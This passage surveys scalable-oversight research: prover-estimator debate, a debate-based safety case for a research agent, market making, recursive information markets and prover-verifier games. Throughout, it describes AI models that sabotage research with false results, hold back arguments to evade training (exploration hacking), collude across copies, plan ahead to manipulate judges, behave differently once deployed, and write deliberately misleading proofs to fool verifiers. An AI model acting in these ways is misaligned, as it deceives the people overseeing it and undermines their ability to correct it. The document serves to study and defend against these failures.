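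For more complicated lies, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some Bob can always produce probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computing power than she does. Their bound on his computation contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each split. The factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split long arguments a few pieces at a time. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find such a Bob instead.

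### What stability excludes

An honest Alice can run into trouble under the same rules. Suppose her answer is right and all 100 steps are true, but Bob gives the same figures as before. He is completely wrong about the answer but only 1 percentage point off on each step. Alice can pick any step and say that 99% is too low, but she gains only 0.01.

Whether this is enough depends on ρ (rho), a number the designers choose in advance to set how fast the stakes rise. In a debate with one split, Alice's starting reward is 1/ρ². If ρ is 4, Bob gives up 1/16, or 0.0625, by telling the truth and only 0.01 by lying, so he will lie. If ρ is 100, he gives up only 0.0001 by telling the truth, so he does better by being truthful. But Alice's reward for honesty is then tiny, and each further level of splitting makes it 100 times smaller.

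Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that honest arguments are stable. Suppose that the answer to each subclaim changes with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε.

For a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, the smallest possible ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false. ρ can be much lower for a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when 400 out of 600 do. To remove the majority, Bob would have to cast doubt on 100 of the 400 favourable studies. If he spreads his doubt evenly across the 400, he gives each a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. Alice can now gain 0.25 by disputing one of his estimates, which is more than the 0.0625 he would save by lying.

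If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, the theorem guarantees her an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of levels. Against a suitable Bob, an Alice who is right only 60% of the time earns at most about 60% of that amount. Her best policy is therefore to always answer correctly, as long as Bob's training keeps up with hers. The first version of the theorem had an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers who have since joined the paper found and corrected the error, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

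The scheme rejects unstable arguments, whether they are true or false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety and note that Alice needs only one stable argument for each true answer. They also prove that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence, although a judge may find it hard to tell whether three pieces of evidence are independent. Barnes praised the mathematics but said the scheme doesn't solve the original examples, because it rules out arguments in which every step has to be right. That excludes most mathematical proofs and much careful reasoning about physics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and using prover-estimator debate for the rest.

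The opponent may be less necessary when many small errors would not change the conclusion. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies computations whose result stays the same if a small share of the human judgements are wrong. Suppose the result stays the same with up to 5% of the judgements wrong. If 5% are wrong, a checker who samples 60 at random will find at least one error about 95% of the time. The full method is more complicated because the model could also lie about which judgements its computation needed, but it requires only one model. That model must still do the whole computation, which prover-estimator debate is designed to avoid.

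Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no single-model method of this kind works for every computation, because the result sometimes depends on every judgement. Debate has its clearest theoretical advantage in those cases, as long as the opponent can find the error. Neither approach solves the problem of fragile arguments with errors that nobody can find.

### From debate training to an honest research agent

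A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what such an argument would have to include if developers relied on debate. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Their example is an AI agent, somewhat more capable than people, that does AI research inside a company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in an offline data centre, does what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research by reporting false results.

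The argument has four claims:

1. Debate training has brought the models close to the best possible play.
2. Models that play this well give wrong answers only rarely.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use.
4. So few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that the argument was not strong with the techniques then available. For the first claim, they lacked what they call exploration guarantees. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries, so a model might engage in exploration hacking, avoiding certain good counterarguments so that training never reinforces them. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back. They had no reliable method for dealing with exploration hacking, and they called their view that it is the main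 obstacle "mostly a hunch". They also had little evidence that ordinary training would find the best strategies in a reasonable time, even if both models tried everything.

The second claim needs a debate format that defeats obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues hoped that prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, would provide one, but they left the space for evidence of stability blank. Alice might also use a word in one sense in one subclaim and another elsewhere, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim would miss the switch. Some true answers may depend on a feel for research that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument.

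The judges must also not share serious biases. In an undated list of open problems, UK AISI asks whether Bob could be allowed to block questions that exploit such biases. The plan also uses a model to imitate human judges, and that model could misrepresent their views, perhaps in collusion with the agent.

To support the third claim, the developers would keep running debates on the agent's answers and actions while it works, and keep retraining it on the results. This can correct gradual drift, but comes too late if a single mistake is disastrous. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit the argument to settings where serious harm takes many bad actions.

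The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions get through. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, about ten will get through. Buhl and colleagues assume that each would be as harmful as possible, so the claim holds only if sabotage takes well over ten. They had no measured figure for how many it takes and would rely on experts to think through possible attacks. An agent might also spread its sabotage over many papers, using statements that are true but misleading. The developers would reset the data centre after every run to stop errors from adding up, but copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

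## Market making: predicting where the judge's belief will settle

In prover-estimator debate, Bob states probabilities and Alice gains by showing that they were wrong. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) had earlier proposed a relative of debate that pairs two models in a similar way, but there the probability is a forecast of what the judge will end up believing. One model, the market maker, makes the forecast, which works like a price. A second model, the trader, earns its reward by saying things that change the price.

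### The loop between the two models

For a yes-or-no question, training goes as follows.

1. The market maker reads the question and gives a price, which is its estimate of the probability that the judge will finally give to "yes".
2. The trader writes an argument meant to move the price as far as possible, in either direction.
3. The market maker reads the argument and gives a new price.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the price stops changing or they reach a fixed limit.
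5. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

Write *p*ₜ for the price at step *t* and *q* for the judge's final probability. The market maker's loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the cross-entropy

−*q* log *p*ₜ − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*ₜ),

which is lowest when the price equals *q*. The trader's reward is the size of the price change, |*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ|.

Suppose the question is whether a new medicine works better than an old one, and the market maker starts at 0.70. The trader points out that the main trial was very small, and the price falls to 0.40. The trader then mentions a larger trial that found a modest benefit, and the price rises to 0.55. The judge reads both arguments and also ends at 0.55. The trader earns 0.30 for the first argument and 0.15 for the second. With natural logarithms, the market maker's loss is 0.738 at the first price, 0.734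 at the second and 0.688 at the last, which is the lowest possible loss when the judge ends at 0.55. Training therefore pushes the market maker to start near 0.55 on similar questions.

After training, the developers keep the market maker and discard the trader. By then, the market maker should be able to predict what the judge would think after hearing an exchange, without one taking place. The trader would be of little use alone, because its goal keeps changing as the market maker learns to predict its arguments.

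The reward model in RLHF predicts what a judge will think of a single answer, while the market maker predicts what the judge will think after a second model has tried to change their mind. Both are trained to match the judge's opinion rather than ground truth.

### What a stable price would mean

The name comes from prediction markets, where people buy shares that pay $1 if they are right about an event. Suppose "yes" shares cost 70 cents and "no" shares cost 30 cents, and someone can lower the event's probability to 40%. With $30 they can buy 100 "no" shares, lower the probability, and hold shares worth $60 on average. The further they move the probability from the price, the more they earn. If the price stays the same while such people are free to trade, presumably none of them can move the probability away from it.

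Hubinger replaces the event with the judge's final belief, and replaces the ways of influencing the event with arguments. A stable price is then an estimate of what the judge would believe after hearing every argument that could change their mind, including arguments nobody has made yet. The scheme is meant to reach this equilibrium.

Debate has a similar aim, but when a question has many possible answers, the judge hears the case for only two, such as Alaska and Bali in the holiday example. For such questions, Hubinger has the market maker give a probability to every answer the judge might write, and the trader can argue for any destination. The final price should then also reflect a good case for Hawaii. Hubinger thinks this probably gives market making a better end point than debate, but does not hold the view strongly.

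A judge who has stopped changing their mind can still be wrong. Some false arguments may remain more convincing than the true ones even after the judge has heard every reply, and Hubinger accepts that market making shares this problem with debate. One commenter on the post described a cruder failure, in which the trader's first argument persuades the judge to ignore everything that follows. The price then makes one big jump and never moves again, and the trader has earned as much as it could from that step.

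Another commenter asked how a market maker would handle a question that takes far longer to settle than any in training. For example, an educated person in 1690 might have asked whether liberal democracy was a good idea, and people still argue about parts of the answer. Hubinger replied that nobody knew enough about neural networks to say, but guessed that a larger model trained with then-current methods would try to deceive its users.

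### Why neither model may plan ahead

Both models have to be myopic, meaning that they seek reward only for the current step. A trader that plans ahead can earn more by revealing its evidence gradually. Suppose it knows five facts in favour of a claim and five against. The price starts at 0.50, and each fact multiplies or divides the odds by four. If the trader alternates between the two sides, the price goes from 0.50 to 0.20 and back five times, which produces ten rewards of 0.30, or 3 in total. A myopic trader would present all five facts against the claim at once, because that produces the largest immediate change, and then all five in favour. The price would fall to about 0.001 and return to 0.50, for a total reward of about 1. The judge would have all ten facts after two steps instead of ten.

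This problem is older than market making. Katja Grace suggested getting the truth from a liar by paying them whenever their information changed your mind. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, concluded that this would not work because the liar would split the information into ever smaller pieces.

The market maker could also gain by planning ahead, because its price affects what the trader says next and so what the judge hears. Even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy loss of 0.688 if the judge ends at 0.55, compared with 0.056 if the judge ends at 0.99. A market maker that planned ahead might therefore set early prices that lead to a one-sided exchange, leaving the judge sure of an answer and easy to predict.

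Hubinger sees market making's need for myopia as an advantage over debate. Debaters must plan within a debate but must not care about later debates, or one of them might behave well during training to act differently once people rely on it. An inspector would therefore have to work out how far ahead a debater plans. In market making, any planning beyond the current step is a warning sign, and Hubinger expects it to be easier to detect whether a model plans ahead at all than to measure how far.

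Myopia does not stop the trader from lying, so Hubinger adds a form of cross-examination, different from the technique of that name in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof. Each argument comes with a stored copy of the trader that wrote it, and in the next round the trader can question the copy or inspect its internal workings. Suppose the trader invents a failed trial of the medicine and moves the price from 0.70 to 0.40. In the next round, it asks the stored copy for details of the trial, gets contradictory answers and reports them. The price returns to 0.70, and the trader earns 0.30 for exposing its own lie. Once the market maker learns to expect such exposures, lies should no longer move the price, and the trader will have no reason to tell them. Cross-examination works only for lies that questioning or inspection can reveal.

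Cross-examination also does nothing to keep the market maker honest, even though that is the model people will use. Hubinger therefore wants the judge to check both models for planning, with help from the market maker and from tools that examine the models' internal computations. A bad result would add to a model's loss. Hubinger acknowledged in the comments that nobody knew whether this would work.

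### How much a short exchange can settle

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on Hubinger's post that market making demands more of the judge than debate does. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, while a market-making judge has to reach the right conclusion from whatever arguments the transcript contains. Using the complexity classes from the 2018 theorem, Shah placed debate at PSPACE and market making only at NP, where the judge needs a complete proof short enough to check.

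Debate settled the sum of eight numbers with three additions, but in market making the transcript has to include all seven. The judge can add only two numbers at a time and has no reason to trust the trader if it says that the last four numbers add up to 21.

Hubinger replied that the trader could cite the market maker's answers to smaller questions. The judge would accept only two kinds of argument. For a list containing a single number, the trader could argue that the sum is that number. For a longer list, the trader could argue that the sum is *z* because the market maker's most likely answers for its two halves are *x* and *y*, and *x* + *y* = *z*.

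Suppose the market maker answers that the eight numbers add up to 47, but gives 23 and 21 for the halves. The trader cites the halves, the judge adds them and gets 44, and the trader earns a reward. The market maker can prevent this only by answering 44 from the start. The same reasoning applies to each half, then to each pair, and finally to single numbers, which the judge can look up. If no trader can earn a reward from any of the market maker's answers, every answer must be right. The judge does at most one addition, however long the list is.

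Hubinger took this further in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). If arguments may cite the market maker's answers, market making can settle every question in EXP, the class of questions that a computer can answer in exponential time, which contains all of PSPACE. If the arguments may also refer to texts too long for the judge to read, the scheme can settle any question a computer could ever settle. The proofs assume that the market maker is perfect and that the judge knows this, and Hubinger notes that the judge might have no way to verify an answer. One commenter pointed out that people probably can't build a machine that answers such hard questions perfectly, so a safety argument that assumes perfect answers probably wouldn't apply to the machines they do build. Hubinger also proved the EXP result for amplification, a scheme in which a model learns to imitate a person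 who can consult that same model, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020).

Shah's main worry about letting traders cite the market maker was that the judge would have to trust unchecked answers from a model still in training. Early in training, a trader can cite a wrong subtotal, and the market maker will then learn from the judge's wrong verdict. Training can recover with sums, because every claim depends on smaller ones and the judge can look up the smallest. In other tasks, two errors can support each other. In Shah's example, the market maker's answers include both "8 − 5 = 2" and "2 + 5 = 8", and the trader can defend each by citing the other. If the equations were much longer, a judge might be able to check the rearrangement but not the arithmetic, and would accept both.

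Hubinger agreed that claims have to rest on simpler claims, and thought a judge could in principle insist on this for any question a computer can settle. Another commenter suggested that correct answers would spread from simple cases to harder ones as long as judges found the straightforward argument more convincing than the roundabout one, but admitted that many subjects have no obvious simpler cases. Shah doubted that people could enforce the rule in practice, though some other argument might often break the circle. Shah thought debate handles circular arguments better because it shows a whole line of support, so the opponent can point out that it leads back to its starting point.

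Shah also doubted that a real judge would listen to only two kinds of argument. Suppose the market maker correctly says that 100 numbers add up to about 1,000. The trader could choose two of the largest, 20 and 30, claim to have picked them at random, and estimate a total of 2,500. If this moves the judge even slightly, the trader has a reason to say it. Hubinger answered that a further argument could undo the effect, and that the trader would no longer gain from the trick once the market maker expected that argument.

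The most serious objection is that the trader earns nothing if the market maker gives the right answer from the start and never changes it, so the trader has a reason to try something else. Shah illustrated this with coins. To add numbers to the example, suppose someone tosses 1,000 coins and 600 land heads. Both models can see all the coins, but the judge sees only one per round, for ten rounds. The judge counts the heads seen so far and assumes half of the unseen coins are heads.

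If the trader reveals a random coin in each round, the market maker can't predict which coins the judge will see. Each coin changes the judge's estimate by half a head, and the market maker's prediction by about as much, so the trader is rewarded every round. Ten coins typically include six heads, which makes the judge's estimate 6 + 990/2 = 501. The market maker therefore learns to predict about 501, although it can see that the answer is 600.

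Hubinger objected that such a trader is not myopic. Shah replied that revealing a random coin earns more reward than the intended behaviour even in the current round, if the market maker has adapted to it. Hubinger then gave a narrower definition, in which a myopic trader chooses the best action against the current market maker and ignores how its own behaviour has shaped what the market maker learned. To train such a trader, Hubinger suggested inspecting the model and using a reinforcement learning method that at least does not reward the wrong kind of planning. Shah still guessed that training would fail to reach the truth in the coin example, even with unlimited data and model capacity.

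Shah is right that in the simple version, without citations, a short transcript can't give the judge enough to work out a long sum. Hubinger showed in reply that citations could remove this limit if the market maker were perfect and the judge followed the right rules. He didn't show that training would produce such a market maker, and the coins are a concrete reason to doubt it. Debate has an advantage here because the theory of zero-sum games gives some reason to expect that two copies playing against each other will approach an equilibrium, though perhaps not in a reasonable time.

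### Paying only for changes that last

Hubinger's scheme rewards the trader as much for moving the price away from the judge's final belief as for moving it closer. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) generalises market making to any kind of decision and rewards only changes that still look like improvements at the end.

They start from a problem with paying for information as soon as the judge has read it, as RLHF does. Suppose a judge has to estimate the chance that a company will go bankrupt, and begins at 0.1. A model knows that the company has missed a loan payment, which would raise the estimate to 0.4. It also knows that the bank had agreed to the delay, which would bring the estimate back down to 0.2. The value of a forecast is its log score, the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A judge who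 hears only about the missed payment expects the new forecast to beat the old one by

0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.31 nats,

where a nat is the unit of the score when the logarithm is natural. A judge who hears both facts expects a gain of

0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.04 nats.

The model therefore earns about seven times as much by leaving out the bank's agreement. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use the same three probabilities but give the gains only for the case where the event happens. Those gains are 1.39 and 0.69 nats, which makes the incentive to omit the agreement look smaller than it is.

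Their remedy, the marginal-value mechanism, delays payment until other copies of the model have had a chance to respond. The first copy gives the judge some information, a second copy adds to it or corrects it, and this continues until the next copy expects to gain nothing by speaking. After each message, the judge notes what they would now decide. At the end, the judge uses everything they have heard to estimate how much each message improved the decision. The reward for message *n* is

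*R*ₙ = E[*U*(*a*ₙ) − *U*(*a*ₙ₋₁) | all messages] − *c*ₙ,

where *a*ₙ is the decision after message *n*, *U* is the value of a decision, *c*ₙ is the cost of the message and E stands for the judge's expectation.

If the first copy mentions only the missed payment, a second copy can now earn a reward by mentioning the bank's agreement. The judge's belief then ends at 0.2. Using that final belief, the judge scores the first copy's move from 0.1 to 0.4 at −0.05 nats and the second copy's move from 0.4 to 0.2 at 0.09. Ignoring any deduction for messages, the first copy would have earned 0.04 by revealing both facts. The same rule would change the rewards in the medicine example. The argument that moved the price from 0.70 to 0.40 would earn 0.004 instead of 0.30, because 0.40 was hardly closer than 0.70 to the judge's final belief. The argument that moved it to 0.55 would earn 0.046.

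The number of copies can't be fixed in advance, because this game is not zero-sum and a fixed group could agree on messages that maximize their total reward. The chance that one more copy will arrive and expose the arrangement is supposed to prevent this.

The paper's main theorem about the mechanism describes its equilibrium. The first copy chooses a message that no later copy gains by replying to, because any reply that seemed worthwhile would meet a worthwhile rebuttal. The later copies therefore all stay silent. If several messages have this property, the first copy picks the one the judge values most on reading it. As in debate, the threat of a reply can keep a model honest even when the judge never sees one. But the theorem assumes that the judge draws exactly the right conclusion from everything they read, so it doesn't cover judges with blind spots.

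A message that survives every reply is also not necessarily the most useful one. In an example from the paper, the judge chooses between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0, and initially prefers the one worth 0. An easily produced argument shows which option is better, but an equally easy objection seems to refute it. A copy would lose 100 by producing the evidence that would answer the objection and gain only 1, so no copy will produce it. The first copy can predict that the objection would go unanswered, so it says nothing, and the judge makes the wrong choice.

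Debate requires that lying be harder than refuting a lie. Even if that holds, the truth loses here because it is easy to attack and hard to defend. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the judge's loss can never exceed some measure of how hard the truth is to defend. Such a bound would help when the truth is easy to defend, but it would add nothing here, since that measure is 100 and the judge can lose at most 1.

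Paying for marginal information is easier when the outcome eventually becomes known. In the mechanism Conitzer designed for that case in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (2012), participants report what they know and are later paid the amount by which their information improved the forecast's score. When the outcome will never be known, the judge's later opinion has to replace it, and participants can influence that opinion. *Evidence Markets* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a market that settles according to scores given to the evidence traders submit, so a trader's forecast of the result depends on which evidence that trader decides to submit. The proposed solution limits, but does not eliminate, what a trader can gain by withholding evidence.

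### Two copies of one model, without training

The first attempts to run market making with language models left out the training. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024), a student project, showed that openly available models could play both roles, but did not implement the reinforcement learning.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a larger experiment with sixteen models, also without training. For each question, one copy of a model acted as the market maker and another copy of the same model as the trader. The market maker gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The trader then had to write one sentence, without making anything up, to move the probability as far as possible in either direction, and the market maker answered again. The exchange ended after ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities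 were within 0.2 of one another. Under this rule, probabilities of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.50 count as settled, although 0.45 means no and 0.60 means yes.

One question was whether it was morally wrong to clean the dishes with dishwashing liquid. The market maker gave this a probability of 0, so the trader could change the prediction only by arguing that using the liquid was wrong. In general, when the market maker is already right and certain, the trader can change its answer only by misleading it.

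The experiment had no separate judge and used the market maker's last answer as the result. Hubinger's market maker instead predicts someone else's final belief, and training corrects it when the prediction is wrong. Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of the market maker's first and last answers and found these average changes, in percentage points.

| Model family | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
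|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely around the averages. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test, and 20 of those were in the GPT and Llama families. The largest gain was 20.1 points, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the justice questions, and the largest loss was 3.5 points, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the ETHICS commonsense questions. Llama's good average on TruthfulQA comes mostly from its largest model, which gained 17.0 points, while the other three gained about 1 point on average.

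Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate. They give no table of debate results and do not describe how they ran the debates, so the comparison is hard to assess. They add that debate sometimes improved more over its own starting point, which suggests the two methods may not have started from the same accuracy.

The experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that the gains came from self-revision alone. The market maker had up to nine more attempts at each question, and it might have improved as much if simply asked to think again. The trader was a copy of the same model with no extra information, and it was instructed to move the price but not rewarded for doing so. Choi and colleagues found that discussion did no better than a simple vote, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

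The two gpt-oss models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, lost accuracy in eight of their ten tests. This may be because the extra rounds mainly gave the other models time to think. The gpt-oss models may also have had less room to improve, which is closer to how Gho and colleagues explain the small gains of larger models. A control would have separated the trader's contribution from the effect of revision if the market maker had revised its answer the same number of times, with a neutral request to reconsider in place of the trader's sentence.

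Even with that control, the experiment would provide little evidence about a trained trader. Gho and colleagues assumed that both models took part in good faith, and did not test deceptive ones. A trader rewarded over thousands of rounds for changing the market maker's prediction could learn which false arguments are effective.

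## Prover-verifier games: training answers that a weaker model can check

If a trader can learn which false arguments work on a judge, the developers can collect those arguments, label them as false and train the judge to reject them. Prover-verifier games include this correction in every round. A weak model, the verifier, learns from ground truth to check the answers of a stronger model, the prover. Each answer that deceives the verifier therefore becomes a training example. The developers hope the prover's answers will become easy to check as well as correct.

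### A prover that always argues for "yes"

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The prover sends the verifier one message, always arguing for "yes", and the verifier is rewarded for answering correctly. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and oppose each other when it is "no".

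A good verifier should be complete and sound, two properties taken from the theory of interactive proofs. It is complete if some prover can convince it whenever the answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is no. Suppose the question is whether a number has a divisor other than 1 and itself, and the verifier can divide but can't search for divisors. It should accept only such a divisor. The prover can then convince it about 91 by sending 7, but no message will convince it about 97, which is prime.

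Whether the players arrive at such a rule depends on which of them commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn from anything the prover's messages reveal, so the prover does best to send messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier commits first, before it sees the questions, the prover has to adapt to the verifier's rule, so the verifier does best to pick a rule that only a true proof satisfies. Anil and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this verifier-first game is complete and sound, as long as the verifier can follow some complete and sound rule. In their experiments they trained both players at once, which is easier but allows another equilibrium, in which the verifier ignores the prover and the prover has no reason to send proofs.

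In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether the single plus sign in a small image of red and blue squares was a particular colour. The verifier could process only part of the image, so the prover had to send it a position to check. After training, the prover sent the position of the plus if the plus was the right colour. Otherwise it sent the position of the most similar-looking patch, and the verifier rejected the claim.

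Anil and colleagues then stopped training the verifier and tried to fool it, first by training the prover further and then by searching directly for messages that would work. The verifier still rejected at least 99% of false claims. Another verifier, which had trained with a fully cooperative prover, rejected none. A cooperative pair can settle on a code, with one message for yes and another for no, and a dishonest prover can then send the "yes" message every time. (The paper's tables label these figures as precision, the share of "yes" verdicts that are right. But a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero, so they must be the share of false claims that the verifier rejected.)

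*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the equilibrium theorem fails without limits on how the players may use chance. In the paper's version of the game, the verifier tries to improve its worst case instead of its average, and it can question the prover over several rounds. With only one message from the prover, the game is limited to NP, where the judge checks a finished proof. Several rounds of questions, some of them chosen at random, make one prover enough for PSPACE, the class that the 2018 theorem reached with two debaters. In theory, a judge who can ask one untrusted model the right questions doesn't need a second model to argue against it. But the verifier has to find those questions itself, while in debate Bob points to the error.

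### OpenAI's 2024 experiment

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried the game with language models from the GPT-4 family. The prover wrote out solutions to grade-school mathematics problems with numerical answers, and the verifier judged whether each solution was correct. OpenAI had pre-trained the verifier with about a thousandth of the computing power it used for the prover.

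Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any error. They trained for a narrower condition, checkability. It requires the prover to give correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier to reject every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Neural networks won't meet either requirement perfectly, so they looked for improvement over several rounds.

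1. The researchers sample right and wrong solutions from the prover and train the verifier to score the right ones higher.
2. They train the prover on a separate set of problems, with an instruction that assigns it one of two roles. The helpful prover earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. The sneaky prover earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
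3. They stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.
4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their original weights, and start again.

The reward in step 2 compares solutions to the same problem. Suppose the prover writes four solutions, and their scores, after subtracting the average, are 2, 1, −1 and −2. If the first is correct and the second is wrong, a helpful prover gains 2 for the first and loses 1 for the second. A sneaky prover's rewards for these two solutions have the opposite signs. Both provers lose 1 for each of the two below-average solutions, whether it is right or wrong.

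This reward prioritises being convincing over following the instruction to be right or wrong, contrary to what the theory recommends. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, which worked less well. With that reward, the two roles kept distinct styles, so a verifier could score well by recognising the style without checking the mathematics. With the reward they preferred, a very small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did no better than chance by the end of the last.

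OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary published with the paper, gives an example of how the sneaky prover changed between rounds. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly calculated that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in round 3 was correct, so a reader who checked only the calculations would have missed the mistake.

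To measure the verifier's progress, Kirchner and colleagues counted the training steps a new, purely adversarial prover needed to fool it. The number generally rose from round to round. Two of their three kinds of attack kept working until round 4 on the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times larger withstood all three for 8,000 steps in every round after the first.

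The method worked for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, the prover's writing deteriorated badly, and one solution to the problem about Shawna's father ended with "385 dollars". The method also failed with a verifier as large as the prover, which didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model like itself, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings. A stronger verifier is therefore not always better in this scheme, and a developer would have to find the right gap between prover and verifier by trial and error.

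The training also produces a model that is good at deception. The same model played both roles, so anyone who deployed the helpful prover would also be deploying the sneaky one, which a change of instruction could bring out. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that models trained to mislead a verifier might learn to manipulate people too. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky prover could supply flawed solutions for training critics.

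### Checking a solution in 45 seconds

The verifier stood in for people, so the researchers also tested how well people could check the solutions. For comparison, they trained another prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable, though the answers were still right.

Kirchner and colleagues then collected 15,983 judgements of the different provers' solutions from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. According to OpenAI's summary, people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from provers trained only for correctness as on solutions from less heavily trained ones. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end they judged its solutions about as well as those of the original prover,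 which had learned from human-written mathematics. The prover thus got better at solving problems without its solutions becoming less readable than they were at the start.

The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. People found its errors harder to spot in later rounds, which would mean tricks learned against a small model also work on people. But this result comes from an earlier pilot with 10 people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected it.

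It is also unclear how much the sneaky role contributes. Kirchner and colleagues ran a version without roles, in which the prover tried to raise its score and the verifier retrained on its mistakes, so a single model was supervised by a judge that kept learning. The verifier generally became harder to fool in this version too. People got no better at judging the solutions, but this finding comes from the same flawed pilot.

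On a harder task, Hammond and Adam-Day compared interaction with a verifier trained alone. The models had to decide whether a Python program did what its description required. Another model had inserted a small bug into half the programs. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Every interactive format beat the lone verifier, the best of them by about 11%. Hammond and Adam-Day then replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the true label during training. This greatly improved the lone verifier's average accuracy but barely changed the accuracy of the interactive formats, so part of their lead probably came from a badly trained baseline. The benefit of interaction was clearer in the worst cases. With the original training, most interactive formats reduced the number of problems that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts.

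### The legibility tax

The helpful prover reached about 60% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only for correctness, according to Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). According to OpenAI's summary, the helpful prover kept half of the improvement from training only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

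They suspected that the tax came partly from their design, in which the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. A person might fill a page with false starts before writing a clean proof, but the prover had to write the clean version straight away. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to rewrite the result. This would also avoid putting training pressure on the first model's reasoning, since such pressure might teach the model to hide its intentions.

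Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) found a related pattern in newer models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, they gave small models the opening part of a larger model's written reasoning and measured how often the small models then reached the right answer. Across 12 open models and about 84,000 pieces of reasoning, the more accurate models tended to help the small ones less, though the correlation was weak (−0.39). The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, ranked second to last in helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first in helpfulness and third in accuracy, so a highly accurate model can still write reasoning that helps weaker ones. The test covers only whether correct reasoning helps a weaker reader, not whether a sneaky prover's reasoning might lead that reader to a wrong answer.

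### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee built the two-model version. They first train a solver to get the right answer, then stop training it. A translator reads the solver's working and writes a solution for the verifier. The faithful translator has to write a convincing solution that keeps the solver's answer, even if it is wrong. The sneaky translator has to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer, so it also receives the true answer in order to avoid it. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones in the output of both translators.

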